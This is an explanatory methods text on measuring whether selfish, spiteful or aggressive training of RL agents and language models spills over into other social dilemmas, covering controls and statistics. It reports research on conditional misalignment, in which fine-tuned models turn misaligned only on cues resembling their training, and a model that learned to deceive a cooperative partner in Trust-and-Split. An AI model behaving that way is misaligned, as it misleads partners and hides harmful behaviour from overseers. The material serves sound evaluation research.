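Many reinforcement learning agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The two often share some network layers. Larger rewards tend to produce larger prediction errors in the critic, and correcting these errors can change the shared layers enough to disrupt the actor.

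Hao and colleagues tested this in MinEx, a game in which two players specialize in different goods and trade. They trained cooperative agents further with Adam, using five different reward multipliers. In one version the critic's errors could change the shared layers, in a second they could not, and a third had no critic. The table shows how many of 60 runs in each group lost cooperation.

| Rewards multiplied by | Critic can change shared layers | Critic cannot change them | No critic |
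|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 |

The game's incentives were equivalent in all of these runs. If the selfish arm in a spillover test received larger rewards than its control, the difference in reward size alone could make it lose more cooperation. This effect does not always occur, since no MinEx run lost cooperation with stochastic gradient descent.

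A standard remedy is to normalize the returns in each arm before the agent learns from them:

**normalized return = (return − average return) / standard deviation of returns**

If every return is four times as large, so are the average and the standard deviation, and the factor cancels out.

Normalization does not help if the agents cooperate because of extra payments whose size is fixed. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, studied such a system, called MATE, in which agents exchange tokens that count as reward. With tokens worth x points, mutual cooperation pays each player R + 2x. A lone defector gets T − x, and its partner gets S + x. For cooperation to be at least as good as defection whatever the partner does, x must meet two conditions:

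**x ≥ P − S and x ≥ (T − R) / 3**

With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier, a token worth 1 point is just enough. If all the game's payoffs are ten times as large, the token has to be worth 10 points.

The researchers tried four patterns of changing rewards in four social dilemmas, with 20 runs for each. Cooperation under MATE deteriorated in all but one combination. Their own method bases payments on the differences between the players' rewards, so the payments scale with the rewards. It sustained cooperation, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. The changes did not affect plain learners with normalized returns, but Altmann and colleagues point out that normalization leaves the incentive to defect in place.

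A tester should normalize rewards in every arm and keep any payments between agents in proportion to the game's rewards. Repeating the selfish training with rewards four times as large would also help. If behavior in the held-out games changes much more with the larger rewards, some of the change probably comes from the size of the rewards.

Language models differ widely in how strongly they respond to payoff size, even without further training. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tested a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the penalties scaled by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of rounds at one scale and 91% at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37% and 45%.

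Keeping the payoffs the same before and after training does not fully rule out payoff scale as an explanation, because the training could change how a model responds to particular numbers. A shift that appears at only one scale is therefore weak evidence of a disposition, and the tester should include scales that did not occur in the narrow training.

The same study shows that telling a model to be selfish and seeing whether cooperation falls is an unreliable way to check the scores. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative." At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated less when told to be selfish, as expected, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more.

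### How a test can miss a real shift

These controls reduce the risk of mistaking something else for selfishness, but a test can also miss a change that appears only in certain situations. Dubiński and colleagues call the equivalent in language models conditional misalignment, in which a model misbehaves in ways that go beyond its training examples, but only when something in the prompt resembles those examples.

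In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. In the version with 20% harmful examples, the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, including one in which the user was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

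The effect was larger in models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions. But when instructed to format its answers as Python strings, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

A selfishly trained agent could behave well in a held-out game until it sees something from its training game. This cue might be the color of the walls, the story in the prompt or the partner's appearance. Each held-out game should therefore come in two versions, one with such cues and one without.

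The control arm has to play both versions, with and without the cue, because a cue could lower cooperation in any agent. Dubiński and colleagues made this kind of comparison with GPT-4.1. When prompts resembled the educational training data, models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code gave almost none.

For a score of cooperation, the extra effect of the cue is:

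**conditional spillover = (selfish arm − control arm, with the cue) − (selfish arm − control arm, without it)**

Suppose both arms score 0.50 without the cue, so there is no spillover. With the cue, the selfish arm scores 0.25 and the control arm scores 0.45, so the conditional spillover is −0.20.

The cue should not include the trained action, because the agent might just repeat it. For example, a tester could train a language model in a Prisoner's Dilemma about two rival companies, then use the same companies in a Dictator Game. If the model gives less only when the companies appear, it has carried selfish behavior into a game with different choices, so it is not just copying the trained action. But the shift depends on the familiar setting, so it is not a disposition that shows in every setting.

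In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, models trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing sometimes claimed to be Hitler when a later prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. A cue can therefore work even if it doesn't share the training instruction's meaning, so it is worth trying several.

A test can also miss a shift because of when it is run. Hao and colleagues multiplied the rewards by four in their version of Clean Up, using stochastic gradient descent and a critic that could change the shared layers. Of 20 runs, 18 failed at least one check of cooperation, but only 11 failed five in a row, and some recovered. Testing saved copies of the agent from several points in training would show whether a change lasts.

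If selfish training makes some agents less cooperative and others more so, their average cooperation may hardly change. In the payoff-scaling study, average cooperation across the five models varied by 15 percentage points between scales, while Grok's varied by 64. The tester should therefore look at each training run as well as the average.

In the table below, each prediction describes what a tester would see if that explanation accounted for the whole shift.

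| Explanation | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | The agent also does worse alone and when rewards are shared | Single-player and shared-reward versions of the held-out games |
| General effects of further training | Control arms change as much as the selfish arm | One arm with cooperative rewards in the same game, matched on steps and policy change; another trained on a game with no other players |
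| Copied actions | The change follows a button, name or position, whatever it does to others | Different button assignments between runs; renamed and reordered moves |
| Changed expectations | The agent cooperates normally once its partner has clearly cooperated | The agent moves second or plays a reliably cooperative bot; both arms train with the same sequence of partner moves |
| Better calculation of payoffs | The agent also makes better choices when its own and its partner's interests coincide | Games with coinciding interests; a goal of helping the partner; an arm trained on economics problems |
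| Reward scale | The shift grows or shrinks when all rewards change by the same factor | Normalized rewards; selfish training at two reward scales; held-out games at several payoff scales |
| A real shift that depends on cues | The selfish arm differs from the control arm only when training cues are present | Held-out games with and without cues, for both arms |

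## How to run the test and read its result

A complete experiment has five stages:

1. Choose a starting agent that plays every game well and cooperates at least some of the time.
2. Measure its behavior in the held-out games, with scripted partners.
3. Copy it many times, then train some copies selfishly in one game and others as controls.
4. Stop all learning and have every copy play the held-out games with the same scripted partners.
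5. Compare the changes in the selfish arm with those in the control arm.

The second stage also shows whether each score has room to fall. If the agent hardly ever cleans the river in Clean Up, the tester should replace that game before training begins. The tester should also write down the main measure, the number of training runs and the smallest change that would matter at this stage, because these choices are hard to make fairly after seeing the results.

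Coins could be the training game and Clean Up the main held-out game. None of the benchmark agents learned to cooperate in Melting Pot's version of Coins, but a simpler version on a five-by-five board is easier. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained agents on that board in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Agents rewarded with only their own points learned to take every coin, while agents rewarded with the sum of both players' points learned to take only their own color. The test could use the summed reward to train the starting agent and then the control arm.

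If all the copies come from one starting agent, the result applies only to that agent. With small networks, a tester can train several starting agents from different random seeds and put copies of each in both arms.

### What the training partner teaches

Rewarding an agent for its own points does not necessarily make it selfish, because the best way to earn points depends on the partner. Lerer and Peysakhovich showed this in the game Coins by training a new agent to earn as many points as it could alongside a fixed-policy player they called the teacher.

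The experiment used three teachers. The cooperative one takes only its own color, and the selfish one takes everything. The third reciprocates by keeping a running estimate of how much its partner has gained by not cooperating. When the total passes a threshold, it plays selfishly just long enough to make the partner lose more than that gain, then cooperates again.

The table shows the average total that a player earns with each teacher, from games between policies that Lerer and Peysakhovich had already trained.

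| Teacher | Player takes only its own color | Player takes every coin |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | 109 |
| Selfish | −56 | 2 |
| Reciprocating | 65 | 32 |

Taking everything earns more reward with the first two teachers, and new agents learned to do so with both. They learned much more slowly with the selfish teacher, which grabbed coins so quickly that a new agent had little chance to practice. With the reciprocating teacher, new agents learned to cooperate.

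The two greedy learners may behave the same way at the end of training but have learned different lessons. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that trains with a constant cooperator gains a point by defecting, so it may learn to exploit anyone who lets it. An agent that trains with a constant defector avoids getting nothing by defecting, so it may learn to protect itself. Only the first lesson is a reason to exploit a trusting partner in another game.

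Language models also learn different things from different partners. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) began with ordinary multi-agent training, in which a model plays copies of itself and each copy learns to increase its own reward. They trained models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, on three social dilemmas, and all the models ended up playing greedily in every game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models at first earned more than they would have from mutual defection, but their rewards gradually fell toward that level.

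Trust-and-Split is the most informative of the three games. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to keep. They earn the most together if they are honest about their hands and let the player with the winning hand take the coins.

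The game and the learner's reward were the same in each run, but the learned behavior differed with the training partner. Models trained with copies of themselves told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. A model trained with a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger and quite cooperative model, learned to deceive it. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for less. When the fixed partner was an agent that Piche and colleagues had trained to reciprocate, the model learned to cooperate.

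Selfish training can have even stranger effects when the partner is also learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each for its own points. Ordinary pairs always ended in mutual defection, with 1 point each per round. The researchers then replaced one player with a "shaper", which learns how its own play affects the other model's learning. The shaper averaged 3.96 points per round and its partner 0.10, so the partner must have kept cooperating with a player that nearly always defected, even though the partner was also trained for its own points. A tester should therefore check what the selfish arm does in its training game before testing it in other games.

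The best partner for the main selfish arm is probably one that always cooperates, as in the experiment by Jiao and colleagues. This removes self-defense as a reason to defect, and the partner behaves the same way in both arms.

Two more arms would be useful if resources allow. One would reward the agent for its own points against a partner that always defects. If exploitation in the held-out games rises after training with the cooperator but not after training with the defector, the agent has learned more than a general preference for defecting. The other arm would reward the agent for its own points with a partner that reciprocates, which should teach it to cooperate. If this agent also becomes less cooperative in the held-out games, practice at defecting can't be the reason.

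### Training for spite and aggression

To train spite, the tester has to reward the agent for other players' losses. A simple reward with a weight λ does this:

**reward = own points − λ × partner's points**

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor training game for this purpose because an agent should defect whether λ is zero or positive, so spiteful training would teach the same moves as selfish training. In Stag Hunt, the two can teach different moves. With the payoffs from earlier and a partner that always chooses stag, the agent's reward is 4 − 4λ for stag and 3 for hare. Hare is better once λ exceeds one quarter, even though choosing it lowers the agent's own payoff by one point.

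This threshold can be compared with the Social Value Orientation scale, where weights of 1 on one's own points and −0.25 on the partner's correspond to an angle of about −14°, just inside the competitive range. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* gave players such angles in their prompts instead of training them with a reward. A trained version could use λ = 0.5, or about −27°, to be well beyond the threshold.

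To train aggression in Commons Harvest: Open, the tester could give the agent a small bonus for each hit on a bot. The control arm would get the same bonus for hitting a post, so that both arms learn to aim. The bots should never fire, because the agent may otherwise learn to retaliate, and a later rise in aggression could be limited to provoked attacks.

### Held-out games at four distances

The held-out games should differ from the training game by increasing amounts. The table gives an example for an agent trained to take every coin when playing Coins with a cooperative partner.

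| Distance | Example | If it learned a habit | If it became more selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game, new partners | Coins with bots that retaliate | Takes every coin with every partner | Takes every coin, unless it expects retaliation to cost more |
| Same payoffs, new world | A version of Pong | Changes only if buttons or images match those in Coins | Tries to score |
| Different dilemma | Clean Up, Gift Refinements | Changes little | Cleans less and returns fewer gifts |
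| No conflict of interest | Collaborative Cooking | Changes little, unless a trained action gets in the way | Cooks as well as the control arm |

Testing the agent with new partners shows only what it learned about the training game. Most of Affonso's 13 scripted strategies respond to the other player. Grim trigger, for example, cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects from then on. Generous tit-for-tat forgives one defection in ten. If an agent exploits a constant cooperator but behaves well with grim trigger, it takes retaliation into account.

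The version of Pong comes from Lerer and Peysakhovich. When a player scores, they gain 1 point and the opponent loses 2, as in Coins when a player takes the other's coin. The pair does best if nobody scores, and agents trained on the sum of both players' points learned to hit the ball gently back and forth. Pong has no coins or grid, so a habit of walking toward coins should have no effect. The starting agent would have to learn Pong along with the other games.

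A tester can move a language model from the training game to a new setting through a series of small changes. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* did this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers removed a hint about the game's equilibrium, then changed the framing, the payoffs and finally the names of the moves. This let them trace the loss of cooperation to the names.

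Testing the agent in different dilemmas provides the strongest evidence for a disposition, especially when the selfish choice requires an action that the training never rewarded. For example, an agent trained in Coins learned to go and take things, but to act selfishly in Clean Up it has to stop doing something useful. The effect there may well be smaller than in Pong, even if the disposition is real.

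If the selfish arm falls behind the control arm in Collaborative Cooking, the tester should suspect lost skill, a disruptive habit or spite.

### A worked example

Suppose the starting agent spends 30% of its active time in Clean Up cleaning the river. After training, the average is 18% in the selfish arm and 27% in the control arm:

**spillover = (18 − 30) − (27 − 30) = −12 + 3 = −9 percentage points**

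These are averages over several training runs, which differ even when every setting is the same. Suppose the changes within each arm have a standard deviation of 8 points from run to run. With n₁ and n₂ runs in the two arms, and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the uncertainty of the spillover is:

**standard error = √(s₁² / n₁ + s₂² / n₂)**

With ten runs per arm, the standard error is √(64/10 + 64/10), or 3.58 points. The 95% confidence interval is the spillover plus or minus t times the standard error, where t is a number that gets larger when there are fewer runs. When both arms have n runs and equal variance, t depends on 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom.

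| Runs per arm | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | t | Margin | 95% interval for the spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.58 | 18 | 2.10 | ±7.5 | −16.5 to −1.5 |
| 5 | 5.06 | 8 | 2.31 | ±11.7 | −20.7 to 2.7 |
| 3 | 6.53 | 4 | 2.78 | ±18.1 | −27.1 to 9.1 |

The interval excludes zero only with ten runs. With three runs, the number Melting Pot used for its benchmark, the data would be consistent with anything from a near-total loss of cleaning to a clear improvement.

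This calculation is the interval form of Welch's t-test. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) recommend that test in *How Many Random Seeds?* when two groups may vary by different amounts. The two arms are likely to do so here, since selfish training may affect some runs more than others. With ten runs per arm, standard deviations of 10 and 4 instead of 8 and 8 would reduce the degrees of freedom from 18 to about 12.

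Even with ten runs per arm, the experiment has only about a two-in-three chance of producing an interval that excludes zero if the true spillover is −9 points. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 14 runs per arm.

A small experiment can also find a difference that isn't there. Colas and colleagues compared two equally good learning algorithms on a simulated running task, with five runs of each. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.031, meaning that a difference this large would be unlikely if the algorithms were equally good. A second method, based on resampling the data, also found a significant difference.

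### Why more episodes can't replace more runs

Testing a trained agent for another thousand episodes takes much less compute than training another agent. But extra episodes only make that agent's score more precise, and you can't tell from them how a second training run would have turned out.

If the true results of different runs have a standard deviation of 8 points, and a single agent's score varies by 20 points from episode to episode, then the average over m episodes varies between runs by:

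**standard deviation = √(8² + 20² / m)**

This is 8.2 points with 100 episodes per agent and 8.0 with 10,000. With three runs per arm, the extra episodes would narrow the margin only from ±18.7 to ±18.1. Increasing the runs per arm from three to ten, with 100 episodes each, would narrow it from ±18.7 to ±7.7.

Chicken is an extreme case. When Garcia Segura and colleagues trained ordinary pairs in this game, each run settled into a pattern where one player always went straight and the other swerved, but which player went straight varied between runs. A thousand more games with one pair would keep producing the same outcome. The researchers used ten runs instead of their usual five to estimate how often each outcome occurred.

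Error bars can hide this problem. Liu and colleagues calculate their error bars for cooperation from repeated tests of the same trained model. These show how much that model's behavior fluctuates, but not how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

The compute time for more runs depends mainly on the training game. Piche and colleagues needed about 6 hours on one H100 graphics processor for each run in the Prisoner's Dilemma and about 48 for Trust-and-Split. Twenty runs would therefore take about 120 hours in the first game and 960 in the second, not counting held-out tests.

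More runs also make it easier to see how the effect varies between agents. An average spillover of −9 points could mean that every agent cleaned about 9 points less, or that three agents in ten cleaned 30 points less and the rest didn't change. When Piche and colleagues trained eight agents to reciprocate in Trust-and-Split, six learned to cooperate and two became greedy. The unsuccessful runs also tended to stop following the required answer format, so their greed may have been part of a wider breakdown. Before training starts, a tester should decide what will count as a failed run, based only on behavior in the training game. The report should give the result with and without the failed runs.

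### Many measures and one main measure

With five measures in each of eight games, a tester has 40 chances to find a difference. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level is:

**1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%**

The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues describe, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, each result needs a p-value below 0.00125. The cleaning result above has a p-value of about 0.02, so it would not pass. To pass with ten runs per arm, the spillover would have to be almost 14 points.

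The tester can avoid losing so much sensitivity by choosing one main measure in advance and testing it at the full 5% level. Cleaning time in Clean Up would be enough for a simple experiment, but a better measure would be one kind of behavior averaged over several dilemmas on the common scale. If the agent was trained with a constant cooperator, exploitation is the natural choice. The other measures help explain the main result, and the tester should correct them for multiple comparisons or label them exploratory.

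### Claiming that nothing changed

An interval that includes zero does not rule out spillover. In the experiment with three runs per arm, the interval also includes a drop of 27 points. Colas and colleagues warn that a nonsignificant test may only mean that the sample was too small.

A claim of no spillover needs an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin, which is the largest change that would still be negligible, for example the largest change in cleaning time that wouldn't noticeably affect the group's supply of apples. If the margin is 5 points, the data must rule out both a fall and a rise of more than 5 points. This means the whole 90% confidence interval for the change must lie between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% because each limit gets its own test at the 5% level.

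Ten runs per arm would not be enough to show that selfish training changed behavior in other games by less than 5 points. The 90% interval would extend 6.2 points to either side of the observed difference, so it would cross the 5-point limits even if the two arms had identical averages. With 15 runs per arm, the interval would fit only if the observed difference were almost exactly zero. The tester would need about 45 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of passing when the true spillover is zero, far more than it would take to detect a spillover of 9 points.

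Even a successful equivalence test covers only the games and measures in the experiment.

### Reading mixed results

Real results may not fully match either view. For example, exploitation could rise while reciprocity stays the same. Suppose that before training, the agent cooperates 90% of the time after its partner cooperates and 30% after its partner defects, and that after training, these figures fall to 70% and 10%. Reciprocity is 60 points both times, so the agent still distinguishes between partners who cooperate and partners who defect, but it cooperates less with both.

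A model can also become more cooperative while responding less to payoffs. Between two late stages of training, the models that Liu and colleagues tested became 14.5 percentage points more cooperative in games that showed them up to 40 past rounds. Meanwhile, the fitted drop in cooperation across the range of payoffs shrank from 12.6 points to 0.75. A model like this may just have learned to cooperate by default, so its higher cooperation rate is weak evidence that it cares more about its partners.

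The conclusions below assume that the selfish arm learned the intended behavior in the training game and that all changes are measured relative to the control arm.

| Result in the held-out tests | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| Exploitation rises in a new world and in several different dilemmas, with no loss where interests coincide | Training shifted a selfish disposition |
| Behavior changes with new partners, but not in a new world or a different dilemma | The agent learned a game-bound habit |
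| Behavior changes in a new world with the same payoffs, but not in different dilemmas | The agent learned something about that kind of dilemma; a weaker general shift is possible if the intervals are wide |
| Exploitation rises and reciprocity is unchanged | The agent treats partners worse but still responds to what they do |
| Exploitation rises only with partners that never retaliate | The agent became more opportunistic |
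| Reciprocity falls and the cooperation rate is unchanged | The agent pays less attention to its partners, which is not the same as selfishness |
| Only provoked aggression rises | The agent learned to retaliate or defend itself |
| Unprovoked aggression rises, and the agent gives up points to harm others | Training shifted a hostile disposition, if this happens in several games |
| Performance also falls where interests coincide | Lost skill or a disruptive habit is likely; spite is possible if the agent also pays to harm others elsewhere |
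| A few runs change greatly and the others hardly at all | The effect depends on the training run; report how many changed and check those runs for lost skill |
| The 95% interval includes zero and the 90% interval extends beyond the equivalence margin | The experiment is inconclusive and needs more runs |
| The 90% interval lies entirely within the equivalence margin | Any average spillover on that measure is negligible in the games tested |
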